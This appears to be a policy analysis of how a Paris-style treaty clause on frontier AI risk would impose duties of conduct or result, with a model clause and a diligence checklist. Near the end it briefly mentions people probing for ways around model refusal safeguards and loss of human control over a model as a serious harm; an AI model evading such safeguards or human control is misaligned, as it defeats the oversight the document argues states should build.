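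The oil and gas cap would have cut emissions by only about 3 Mt in 2030, so cancelling it barely affects the gap. A judge would need similar figures for each of the other changes, and would also have to count the measures that governments strengthened or introduced. As of December 2025, for example, the federal government still planned to raise the carbon price to $170 a tonne by 2030.

Canada is a rich country, so it could hardly use a lack of means as an excuse. Nor could it blame the provinces, because international law attributes the conduct of regional governments to the state. It has a better excuse in the loss of emission credits. Quebec and California run a linked carbon market, and Canada used to count credits from it towards its 2030 forecast. It stopped after the United States announced its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which Environment and Climate Change Canada says prevents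 the credits from counting under the Agreement's rules. Canada had no control over the withdrawal, but it could still have looked for other cuts to make up the difference.

Whether Canada is in breach would therefore depend mainly on evidence about the period since 2023. The government would need to show that it replaced the policies it abandoned with others at least as effective, or that it had no further reasonable means of closing the gap. A claimant would need to identify available measures that the government knowingly left unused.

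### Who can judge under the Paris Agreement

None of the Paris Agreement's three review processes can find a state's measures inadequate. Rajamani argues that this is the weak point of the 2025 opinion. The Court strengthened states' obligations, but the bodies that review states' performance must still defer to them.

Technical experts come closest. They check whether the information in each party's two-yearly report is clear and consistent. The rules forbid them to make political judgments or review the "adequacy or appropriateness" of a party's pledge or domestic actions. They could tell State C that it had left out an assumption behind its figure of 546 Mt, but not that its measures were too weak to meet its pledge.

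In a session that the Agreement calls facilitative, other governments then discuss each party's progress in carrying out and achieving its pledge. A diplomat could presumably ask State C why its forecast was so far off, and C would have to take part, but the session would not end with a ruling.

The compliance committee may not examine the content of pledges or reports, and it can open a case on its own initiative only over a missing pledge or certain other procedural failures. If States A, B and C all filed their documents on time, the committee could not open a case against any of them for neglecting to pursue measures. A party can ask the committee to look at that party's compliance more broadly, though a government that suspects it is in breach has little reason to do so. The Agreement also requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

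The global stocktake assesses whether climate action is adequate, but only for all the parties together. Its rules exclude any "individual Party focus". In 2023 the parties could therefore acknowledge that the world was off track without saying which of them was responsible.

These limits are deliberate. Rajamani thinks the review bodies largely work as the parties intended, and governments that insisted on setting their own pledges were unlikely to let a committee of experts judge them. Anyone drafting a similar clause for frontier AI would have to decide whether to give its review body the power that the Paris bodies lack.

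A court can go further if it has jurisdiction. The dispute clause of the 1992 climate convention also applies to the Paris Agreement. It lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice only if both have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and very few have done so under that clause. Otherwise, if negotiations fail, either side can ask for a conciliation commission, which can only make recommendations.

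National courts have been more active. In January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled in favour of Greenpeace and residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It found that the Netherlands was acting unlawfully because its climate policy did not make an equitable contribution to limiting warming to 1.5 °C, and it cited the 2025 opinion in support of that threshold, as Rajamani notes. National courts usually apply national law or human rights law, and not every country's courts will hear these claims. But they can use the reports that states submit to the UN under the Paris system. These set out a state's pledge, measures and progress, so a judge can begin most of the six steps with the government's own figures.

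## Whether states already owe a duty of diligence over frontier AI

No treaty requires a state to pledge and pursue a policy on frontier AI, but a state may owe diligence over AI under rules that already bind it. The best established of these is its human rights duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life, whatever their source. The customary duty to prevent serious cross-border harm probably covers some physical damage that AI might cause. A general duty of diligence between states, covering every danger from AI, is much harder to establish.

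### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary approach in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They contend that precaution applies even though scientists disagree about whether AI threatens extinction at all. They cite treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety as evidence that precaution has spread beyond the environment and become a general principle of international law.

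The reliance on precaution is the weakest step in the argument. The paper's footnotes cite a World Trade Organization panel that observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle or a customary rule. Some lawyers also read precaution as permission to regulate, not as a duty to do so. On that reading, precaution would help a government defend an AI law against a trade complaint but would not oblige it to pass one.

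The right to life provides a better basis, because human rights treaties already protect it and international bodies hear complaints about it. A state must not kill arbitrarily and must also protect people from dangers that others create. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in 2019 that this protection requires due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats", and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty in cases about a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes.

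It is less clear how much evidence of danger a complainant needs. In cases about police protection, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person. The risk of extinction by AI would hardly meet that test. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on cases about wider dangers, including one in which the Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. But it found no violation of the right to life, reasoning that Australia still had time to act. The duty therefore better fits a nearer danger, such as a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

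Human rights law does not directly bind AI companies, and the UN's principles on business and human rights are voluntary. The duty falls on states, which must regulate private developers. This duty may also cover threats to people abroad, since the Inter-American Court of Human Rights holds states responsible for significant damage that activities on their territory cause elsewhere.

From these cases and the law on precaution, Druzin and colleagues derive several tasks for a state:

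- assess the risks of AI continuously
- set up a legal framework for licensing, security and supervision, and make practical safety measures compulsory
- exchange information with other states and cooperate in reducing the risks
- investigate serious harm, hold those responsible to account and give victims redress

They would also like developers to prove that a product is safe before releasing it, though they concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks enough international support. In the pulp mill case, the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from precaution. They leave the form of regulation to later work, so a government that accepted their whole argument would have to regulate without knowing which models needed a licence.

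Critics object that AI's benefits are certain while the danger of extinction is speculative. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who is a prominent critic of precaution but accepts it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. His view supports taking some action, but it does not show that diligence requires the most restrictive measures available.

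### Several duties in place of one

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, treat due diligence as a standard of conduct within many existing duties, so they don't rely on a new principle. Together these duties form a "patchwork" that applies to AI as it does to any other technology. The table sets out four of them, mostly following Coco and Dias's reading.

| Existing duty | What triggers it | When is the state in breach? |
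|---|---|---|
| Not to let others use its territory against the rights of other states | The state knows, or should know, of the act | Once the act takes place |
| To prevent significant cross-border harm | A risk of such harm | Once harm occurs and the state fails to compensate for it |
| To protect human rights | A foreseeable threat to people within its jurisdiction | Possibly before any harm, as the Human Rights Committee holds for the right to life |
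| To ensure respect for the laws of war | A foreseeable violation in armed conflict | Once the violation takes place |

The last column matters most for frontier AI. If a state is in breach only after harm occurs, no other state can establish a breach while a catastrophe is still avoidable. It is arguable whether a state can breach the duty to prevent cross-border harm before harm occurs. The International Law Commission's early drafts gave an affected state no remedy for poor prevention alone (Pemmaraju, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, 2023). In the pulp mill case, however, the Court found procedural breaches without proof of damage. Uruguay owed those procedural duties under a treaty, but a state that skipped a risk assessment required by customary law might also be in breach before any accident.

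Coco and Dias argue that a government cannot plead ignorance because AI is unpredictable, since it is well known that these systems can fail in situations they weren't trained for. For example, a state that lets local companies use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad that the software never learned to recognise should have known that the software might injure those people's rights. The argument is less convincing for frontier AI, because a government may know that models sometimes fail without having reason to expect a specific disaster from a specific model.

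The Commission faced a similar problem after the Bhopal disaster, when gas escaped from an American-controlled chemical plant in India. A 1989 draft made a state accountable only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the dangerous activity. A later version presumed that the state knew, unless evidence showed otherwise. According to Pemmaraju, who later led the work, this did not satisfy developing countries, which often could not assess what foreign companies were doing on their territory. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre could make the same complaint about a model being trained there.

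Coco and Dias recommend measures such as impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and human involvement. They also advise states to avoid machine learning when nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions, and perhaps to return to older, rule-based software. They wrote the chapter in 2021, when they could still describe virtually all AI applications as narrow. Taken literally, their advice on machine learning would stop governments from using any frontier model, which is more than a standard of reasonable care would normally demand.

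### The case against a general duty

The duty to prevent cross-border harm developed mainly around pollution and industrial accidents. The Commission's 2001 articles on the subject cover only activities with physical consequences across a border. An AI-controlled power system that blacked out a neighbouring country might fall within them, but a flood of AI-generated election propaganda probably would not. Coco and Dias reply that the principle is older than environmental law, and that the lawyer who first led the Commission's work never meant to confine it to ecology. This is a fair point about the principle's history, but courts have worked out its detailed requirements mostly in environmental cases.

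Those who argue for a broader rule usually cite the *Corfu Channel* case. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania should have warned the ships. It based this duty on considerations of humanity, freedom of navigation, and the principle that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to infringe the rights of other states.

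Kenny (2023) argues that the principle that states must not knowingly let their territory be used to violate other states' rights does not imply a general duty of diligence. On his reading, Albania's obligation in the Corfu Channel case came from foreign ships' right of innocent passage through its waters. The Court always identifies a specific rule before asking what diligence that rule requires. In its 2007 genocide judgment, it expressly declined to set a general approach for all duties of prevention.

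Coco and Dias agree with him that diligence needs another duty to attach to. But they read the *Corfu Channel* principle as such a duty for all states, while he thinks it only helps to explain a ruling about shipping. The Court's wording supports their reading, since it spoke of "every State's obligation" and called the principles "general and well-recognized". Even so, a general duty of this kind would cover only uses of its territory that a state knows, or should know, about. UNIDIR notes that the Court would not infer knowledge merely because the source of harm was on the state's territory.

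States have argued for years about whether a duty of diligence applies to cyberattacks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts through computer networks, but called this a voluntary, non-binding norm. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, concluded in 2017 that a binding rule already existed. Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation, while Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have expressed doubts.

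Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) argue in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’* that states' older duties apply in cyberspace by default, even if states have agreed on no special rule for it. They therefore think the all-or-nothing debate misses the point. Kenny sees this argument as an attempt by scholars to fill a gap that states have left open. He finds too little state practice, and too little sign that states feel legally bound, to support a customary rule.

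The cyber dispute weakens the case for a general duty over AI. Governments could not agree after years of talks about hacking that diligence binds them, so they are unlikely to have tacitly accepted it for a newer technology. A rule copied from the cyber norm would also demand little. UN experts said in 2021 that the norm applies when a state is aware of a wrongful act or someone has notified it in good faith, and that it does not require the state to monitor all network activity. Under such a rule, a government could avoid responsibility for a dangerous model by never examining what its developers were building. The dispute does not affect the duty to protect life, because that duty comes from human rights law.

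### The debate in 2026

The Commission's new study of due diligence has not settled the matter. Ridings (2026), in the Cambridge lecture *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, described how scholars had moved from treating due diligence as a customary duty in its own right to treating it as a standard attached to other duties. In the Commission's July debate, Oyarzábal allowed that it might find no general customary rule or principle, in which case regional or specialised practice might still be useful. He also reported that several states had argued in the climate proceedings for a broader duty that would extend beyond environmental harm and would not require significant damage.

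Two of his other points are relevant to AI. He thought that better technology raises the standard for what a state ought to know, which would make it harder for a government with a capable testing institute to claim ignorance. He also noted that human rights bodies increasingly expect states to regulate companies to prevent violations abroad, but that nobody has clearly separated the state's duty of diligence from the company's.

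In June 2026 UNIDIR reported that states still disagreed about the legal status of due diligence in cyberspace, the conduct and knowledge it requires, and how serious the harm must be to trigger it. UNIDIR writes that, whatever its legal status, diligence in practice depends on whether a state has power over the source of a risk and knows of or anticipates the risk. For frontier AI, that would place most of the burden on the few states where the leading developers are based.

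### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. The convention aims to make AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Druzin and colleagues call it the first binding international treaty to address risks from AI, but note that it does not specifically address extinction.

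The convention contains duties of both kinds. Article 16 requires each party to adopt or maintain measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks from AI. A court could treat this as an obligation of result, like the duty to adopt climate policies under the 1992 convention. A state would then meet it by having measures that could work, and enforcing those measures would be an obligation of conduct. Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with the convention's values. This is an obligation of result, which a government meets by making the assessment in good faith, even if it decides against a ban.

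Much of frontier AI development falls outside these duties. The convention largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use and activities that protect national security. A company could therefore train a dangerous model, and most of the convention would not apply until the company was ready to release it.

The convention enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it had not entered into force by March 2025. A signature alone does not create these duties, so relying on the convention against a particular state requires both its entry into force and that state's ratification. The Council's treaty register lists both.

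### What a national policy does in law

A government does not normally promise other states anything by publishing a national policy on frontier AI risk. The policy can still be evidence in a dispute about some other duty, often against the government that wrote it.

A state's AI policy can be evidence of what the state knew and what it was able to do. If the policy identifies a risk that advanced models could help terrorists make biological weapons, the government can hardly say later that this danger was unforeseeable. If the policy gives a safety institute a budget, skilled staff and the power to inspect models before release, and the institute inspects none, a court would have good evidence that the state had the means to reduce the risk and did not use them. An announcement without money or legal powers would be much weaker evidence of those means.

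A state that ought to have known about a risk cannot rely on having written nothing down about it. Other evidence, such as a developer's published safety report, could show that the danger was foreseeable.

A national AI policy is weaker evidence that the state accepts an international duty, because governments regulate AI for many domestic reasons. Even a hundred such policies would not create a customary duty if every government regarded its own as legally optional.

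A policy could bind the state towards others if it met the strict test for unilateral declarations, which requires above all a clear intention to be bound. A strategy written for ministries and companies would almost certainly fail. A president's declaration to the UN General Assembly that her country undertakes, as a matter of international law, to keep untested frontier models off the market would come much closer to passing.

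In separate but related work, the Commission is studying non-binding agreements, such as joint declarations by governments. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, explains that under the Commission's provisional definition these agreements create no rights or obligations "as such". Those words leave room for indirect effects, such as helping to show how states interpret an existing treaty. A non-binding declaration at an AI summit might therefore influence how a court reads a treaty between the same governments, even though none of them could sue another for ignoring the declaration itself.

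## Choosing between conduct and result when drafting an AI pledge clause

Existing law gives states at most scattered duties over frontier AI, so governments that want a general duty to pursue a national policy would have to write one. The best clause would probably combine obligations of result for acts a government controls, such as naming a regulator, with obligations of conduct for outcomes it can only influence, such as keeping criminals from misusing a model. The argument for combining them relies on an analogy with climate law.

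### The arguments for each form

Governments often settle for duties of conduct because they cannot agree on anything stricter, but Mayer argued in 2018 that such duties have merits of their own. He pointed to the unpredictable cost of meeting a target over a decade or more, and contended that duties of conduct also encourage more states to take part and to be more ambitious.

Suppose forecasters tell a government that its policies will cut emissions by 30% to 45%, depending on the price of batteries. If missing the pledge is a breach, a cautious government will pledge 30%. If it owes only effort, it can pledge 45%. But it could also make that pledge without trying very hard, so the argument that a duty of conduct encourages ambition depends on someone checking the effort.

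A duty of result is easier to enforce than a duty of conduct. Anyone with the emissions figures can compare them with the target, and the government cannot excuse a miss by citing a drought or a lost vote in parliament.

Werksman records that supporters of binding climate targets also claimed that binding agreements involve parliaments, survive changes of government better and give national courts something to apply. But these are advantages of binding treaties in general, including those that impose a duty of conduct.

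### Kyoto's record

The Kyoto Protocol is the obvious test of duties of result. Critics told the Paris negotiators that Kyoto had deterred states from taking part and had produced no response when parties missed their targets or withdrew. According to Werksman, its defenders replied that the problem was the unwillingness of the United States and other large economies to act on climate change, which no legal form could have fixed.

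The critics have a good case on participation. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that Kyoto's strict targets probably discouraged some countries from joining and that the freedom Paris allows probably encouraged them. Werksman notes that nearly every party to the Paris Agreement submitted a pledge, and that many of these pledges contained the party's first target for cutting emissions.

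States complied with the Kyoto Protocol better than its reputation suggests. All 36 that remained bound for the whole period stayed within their limits, although Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* says that many countries fell short of their targets by the 2012 deadline. Several emitted more at home than their targets allowed, but the protocol let them cover the excess with allowances and credits from abroad. A duty of result can also reward states for luck, as it did when the collapse of Soviet-era industry after 1990 cut some states' emissions so far below the baseline that they hardly had to try.

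Canada promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they rose. In December 2011 it gave notice of its withdrawal, which took effect a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended. A country that exceeded its target had to make up the excess in the next period, with 30% added, but Canada left before anyone could apply this penalty.

When drafting a clause, it matters that a state can breach a duty of conduct earlier than a duty of result. Kyoto measured each state's total emissions over five years, so a state that expected to miss its target could withdraw before it was in breach. If Canada had instead been obliged to make an effort and had made too little, it would have been in breach well before 2012, and withdrawing would not have erased that breach.

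The Paris Agreement's duties of conduct have not kept every state in, since the United States has twice decided to leave. It is also unclear whether they have made pledges bolder. Rajamani reports that the vast majority of targets for 2035 are incompatible with limiting warming to 1.5 °C, though nobody knows what the same governments would have promised under a duty of result. The evidence for Mayer's argument is stronger on participation than on ambition.

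### Where frontier AI differs from emissions

If a pledge imposed a duty of result under which no state may allow an AI catastrophe, nobody could establish a breach until it was too late. Such a duty might still seem necessary because the harm could be irreversible. A state that misses its climate target by five percentage points does somewhat more damage and can try to catch up, but a government may have no such chance if its weak supervision lets a terrorist group use a model to make a pathogen.

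Duties of result are more useful when they apply to precautions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would subject developers to rigorous oversight, including compulsory audits, above a threshold of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more restrictive and would have states forgo some beneficial AI capabilities to avoid a race towards systems far more capable than people. It concedes that such an agreement "is not going to be implemented tomorrow" and sets out stages for reaching it.

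Far fewer states matter for frontier AI development than for emissions. The Paris negotiators accepted weaker duties partly to bring in almost every country. An AI treaty could achieve a good deal with just the few states that host the leading developers, which makes strict duties more feasible in principle but also gives each of those states something close to a veto. Werksman recalls that an agreement excluding the United States from the start was "unthinkable" in Paris, and such an agreement would be at least as hard to imagine for AI.

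A small club would also not be enough to prevent misuse. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* points out that AI capabilities spread easily once they exist as software. A state with no AI developers may still host people who misuse downloaded models, so it makes sense to ask more states to try to prevent misuse than to supervise developers.

A five-year cycle is too slow for AI. A policy written in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, would only now be due for replacement. Annual updates would suit the technology better, perhaps with an extra one after a serious incident. They would mean more paperwork, though, and many governments missed the last Paris deadline even with five years to prepare. The pace of change is also a reason to put technical thresholds in an annex that the parties can revise quickly, rather than in the treaty's main text.

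Secrecy makes duties of conduct especially hard to check. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, but they cannot easily tell how carefully its officials tested a model. Companies keep their methods secret, as governments do with anything connected to national security. Closer inspection could also leak sensitive information, which the proposal on superintelligence lists among the drawbacks of verification. A duty to produce something visible, such as an incident report, is much easier to check.

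The Paris negotiators faced a similar measurement problem with adaptation, or preparing for the effects of climate change. Werksman explains that they kept those provisions soft partly because a country's "resilience" is hard to baseline and progress is hard to measure. Safety from AI, like resilience, is harder to measure than tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a national safety target is poorly suited to a duty of result.

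### Which AI duties should demand a result

The five steps for classifying a clause can also help a drafter choose its form. The most useful step is to ask whether the government controls the outcome.

| Possible duty | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a national frontier AI risk policy by a fixed date | Result | The government writes the document |
| Name an authority responsible for it | Result | The government can appoint one |
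| Give that authority power to inspect developers | Result | The state makes its own laws, though parliament may have to agree |
| Report serious incidents to other parties within a fixed time of learning of them | Result | The government already has the information |
| Find out about serious incidents | Conduct | Companies may conceal them or fail to notice them |
| Keep its own agencies from using untested models | Result | The agencies are part of the state |
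| Prevent theft and criminal misuse of models | Conduct | Thieves and criminals act against the state's wishes |

The clause needs both duties on incidents. If a state only had to report the incidents it knew about, it could comply by never asking its developers any questions. If it also had a duty to find out about incidents, it would gain nothing by not asking, though compliance with that duty is harder to judge.

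The power to inspect developers is the most difficult case. The Obama administration could not accept a Paris target that might need new legislation, and a government with a hostile parliament would object to an inspection duty for the same reason. One solution is for each state to pass the necessary law before it ratifies the treaty, so it never promises a law that its parliament might reject. That would delay some ratifications, but every party could then meet the duty from the first day.

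This division resembles the hybrid that *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) recommends for a framework convention on AI, which would combine a wide scope with specific obligations on issues where states already agree. States are more likely to agree on naming an authority than on how much risk is acceptable.

### A model clause

A clause in the Paris form could read:

> Each Party shall prepare, communicate and maintain a national frontier AI risk policy that it intends to carry out, and shall renew it every year. Each Party shall pursue domestic measures, including monitoring and enforcement, with the aim of achieving the objectives of that policy.

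The first sentence creates duties of result, which together require each state to have a current policy. To "prepare" a policy, a government must settle its aims and the measures it plans. To "communicate" it, the government must send it to the other parties, so an internal strategy would not be enough. "Maintain" and "intends" have the same effect as in Article 4(2), so a state may not drop its policy without replacing it, and it may not submit one in bad faith. The state must also "renew" its policy every year.

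The second sentence creates a duty of conduct. As in Article 4(2), a state must "pursue" adequate measures but is not required to achieve their aim. The sentence mentions monitoring and enforcement because a government could otherwise argue that passing a law was enough. It also begins with "Each Party", which avoids the argument over whether the plural "Parties" in Article 4(2) binds each state individually.

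Changing one word can turn the clause into something quite different:

| Original word | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "intends to carry out" | "undertakes to carry out" | The state owes the performance of its policy, so failing to carry it out is a breach |
| "with the aim of" | "with the effect of" | The second sentence becomes a duty of result |
| "shall pursue" | "should pursue" | The second sentence becomes a recommendation |
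| "shall pursue" | "will pursue" | Lawyers can argue about whether there is a duty at all |
| "shall pursue" | "shall adopt" | The state owes a result, which is to have measures that could work |

The clause needs a shared goal beside it, since a state could otherwise comply by pledging to hold one conference a year and holding it. The treaty could define a national frontier AI risk policy as one capable of making an adequate contribution to preventing serious harm from frontier AI developed or used under the state's jurisdiction. This definition borrows the Court's test for climate pledges, but "serious harm" is much vaguer than 1.5 °C, so the parties would have to add examples, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model.

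Negotiators should agree on what features a pledge should have before the treaty opens for signature. The Paris parties left this open. Rajamani describes how they returned to the question in 2018 and 2024 and then postponed it to 2026, still disagreeing about whether there should be any guidance. Once governments have joined on the understanding that they may pledge what they like, they have little reason to give up that freedom.

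### What a review body would need

A duty of conduct has little practical effect if nobody may judge the conduct, and the Paris review bodies may not judge whether a state's measures are adequate. An AI review body would need at least four powers that those bodies lack or have only in part:

1. To require a fixed list of information, including test results, inspection records and the resources of the national authority.
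2. To question officials and check their answers against other evidence, such as audits of developers.
3. To open a case without the consent of the state concerned.
4. To state publicly, with reasons, whether the measures were reasonably capable of achieving the policy and whether the state enforced them.

Under the Paris rules, parties supply much of the information about their pledges only "as applicable". Rajamani explains that a state can therefore limit what it must report by choosing a certain kind of pledge. An AI clause with the same wording would let a state submit vague reports if its aims were vague.

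Reviewers would only have to compare a state's conduct with its declared aims, which governments might find easier to accept than having outsiders choose their policy. A separate finding on whether those aims met the shared goal would be more controversial. If negotiators could agree on only one kind of finding, the one on conduct would be more valuable, because the second sentence of the clause depends on it.

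The audits described in *International Agreements on AI Safety* are a possible source of evidence. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee these audits of models, information security and governance practices. Although the audits would examine companies and the review body would judge governments, a series of failed audits would suggest that a government's rules were not working. Since most of the institutes belong to governments, no institute should review its own state.

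Secrecy would limit what reviewers could assess. They could read sensitive material at a secure site and publish only their conclusions, but some governments would still refuse to show them anything about military systems. The treaty could let a state withhold such material if it says what kind it has withheld. Reviewers could then give the state no credit for measures they had not seen.

Penalties matter less. The Kyoto Protocol's compliance system could impose binding sanctions, but Canada still withdrew. Even without penalties, a public finding of inadequate effort would go further than anything the Paris bodies can issue, and other states, national courts and voters could use it.

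### Whether courts will harden the wording

When negotiators choose between words like "shall" and "will", they assume that courts will respect the difference. In September 2025 Daniel Bodansky and Susan Biniaz, a former lead climate lawyer at the US State Department, warned on the blog *EJIL: Talk!* that the 2025 climate opinion might undermine this kind of diplomacy. Lang and Koecke, in *Rising to the Occasion*, quote their concern that it could have "unintended chilling effects" on climate negotiations. If a court may later read soft wording as a duty, a cautious government has reason to refuse the wording altogether.

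The Court gave such governments some grounds for concern. It treated "will" in Article 4(3) as prescriptive. It also found that 1.5 °C is now the primary goal, although Article 2 names "well below 2 °C" first, and based this finding on two decisions the parties adopted at climate conferences in 2021 and 2023. Rajamani objects that both decisions reaffirmed the full range, and that the Court did not examine whether the parties had agreed to drop the higher figure. A diplomat who accepted the 2021 text as a political gesture might be more careful about accepting similar texts in future.

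Lang and Koecke answer that climate change is the most urgent challenge of our time and should hardly be the one issue on which courts don't clarify the law. They add that the Court stayed within its role because it relied on established principles and did not rule on the responsibility of particular states. The international lawyer Lucas Carlos Lima goes further and welcomes the constraint on negotiators, who he says must now work "within law, not around it".

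These replies defend the Court's right to interpret the treaty, but they don't show that negotiators will be as willing to compromise as before. There is little evidence so far. Rajamani notes that the decisions of the November 2025 climate conference in Belém did not mention the opinion and that the conference's main decision repeated the full temperature range. Governments may have been protecting their earlier compromise, or they may have been unable to agree on anything new.

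The warning is more serious for AI, because governments that dislike the risk can decline to sign a treaty. Careful drafting could reduce the risk. The treaty could specify that the second sentence requires effort and does not guarantee an outcome, which would also make it harder for a court to read "pursue" as one did when interpreting the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could add that later decisions of the parties change the meaning of the clause only if the parties state this in the decision. This would be a concession by states that want the duty to grow stricter over time, because it would stop a court from tightening the clause on the basis of conference decisions.

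### Published proposals and the Manchester Compact

Several writers have suggested a Paris Agreement for AI, but they discuss its general structure more than the verbs in its clauses. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From the Paris Agreement* (2026) says a single binding global treaty may be untenable because national interests and technological capacities differ too much. It cites literature suggesting that imposed goals do not increase participation and that complete freedom to set goals does not produce results. It proposes a hybrid with shared goals and peer accountability, which states would introduce in phases, with technical assistance and allowances for developing countries. It ends by favouring separate layers for different domains of AI.

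The proposal describes the Paris model as combining these elements with "voluntary commitments". States do choose the level of their pledges, but they must make a pledge and pursue it. A drafter who took the phrase literally would leave out both sentences of the model clause. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* also calls for something "more flexible than a classic treaty", but it puts more emphasis on verification, which a duty of conduct badly needs.

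The closest thing to an official proposal comes from Britain. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact and set out four "guardrails" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The announcement does not specify whether the compact would be a treaty or whether states would make individual pledges under it. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

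The four guardrails would need different legal forms if governments turned them into duties:

| Guardrail | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Conduct, since no government can guarantee how every model behaves |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | Result for adopting a reporting law, conduct for making companies obey it |
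| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Result, if the duty is to give experts a legal right of access |
| AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Conduct |

Britain wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It may not get every major power to agree. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. If the agreement is a political declaration, as G20 leaders' agreements normally are, it will create no legal duty of conduct or of result, even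 if its text uses "shall" throughout.

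## What the duty would require of a state with a frontier AI risk policy

If the model clause were in force, a state that had communicated a frontier AI risk policy under it would owe the other parties a serious effort to carry out the policy, through measures reasonably capable of achieving its aims. No court has applied such a duty to AI. The closest guide is the list of elements the International Court of Justice used for climate change in 2025, though applying each element to AI needs its own justification.

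### A checklist for diligence

The table adapts the Court's elements to AI and cites the paragraphs of the 2025 climate opinion they come from. "Paper compliance" means producing laws, institutions or reports that have no effect on what developers do.

| Element | Minimum act | Evidence of it | Sign of paper compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers (paras. 281–282, 428) | Pass a law that lets officials demand information, inspect developers and delay a release | The law in force and examples of its use | Powers that depend on regulations nobody has issued |
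| An authority with staff and access (253, 290–292) | Fund a body with enough specialists and a right to test models before release | Budgets, staffing records and dates of access | Vacant posts, or access only to models already on sale |
| Active search for risk information (283–285) | Test models, question developers and follow outside research | Questions sent, answers received and test results | A file of developers' press releases |
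| Assessment before dangerous steps (295–298) | Finish the assessment before the decision it concerns | A dated report and a record of how it affected the decision | Reports that come out after release or never change anything |
| Monitoring and enforcement (282) | Check developers after release and penalise violations | Inspection records, orders and fines | Known violations with no consequences |
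| Revision when evidence changes (284) | Review the policy at fixed intervals and after major findings | Successive versions, with reasons for the changes | The same text with a new date |
| Notice to affected states (299) | Warn other states early enough for them to act | Dated warnings and records of consultation | A general statement after the damage |

Private companies build most frontier models, but a state is still responsible for its own failure to regulate them. The Court reasoned this way about private emitters in paragraph 428 of its opinion, and the same reasoning applies to AI developers. A voluntary agreement with developers might be enough while they all honour it, because a duty of conduct lets the state choose its means. The government still needs a fallback in case a company refuses to cooperate, since passing a law then could take longer than releasing a model.

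The authority must be able to test a model before the public can use it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, shows that a state can build this capacity fairly quickly. AISI reports that in about two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. A judge should give a state less credit for an authority that exists formally but has no staff who can run tests.

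Developers' published reports are a poor substitute for asking them questions. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stated in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which the company was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. An outside evaluator read the private version. A government that had the power to demand that version but relied on the public report would have missed the company's doubts.

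In environmental law, an assessment has to come before the project. The reason is even stronger for AI, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Court leaves the content of an assessment to each state, so governments need not all use the same tests, but they have to decide which steps are dangerous. Release is the obvious one, but a developer may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it. A state that has promised only pre-release evaluations can ignore internal use without breaking its promise, although its policy may then be too weak for the treaty's shared goal.

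Monitoring has to continue after release because developers rely on safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and people keep looking for ways around them. The authority needs to know whether the safeguards still work and needs the power to order developers to fix them.

The tests also go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. An authority that keeps using last year's tests may therefore run many tests and learn very little.

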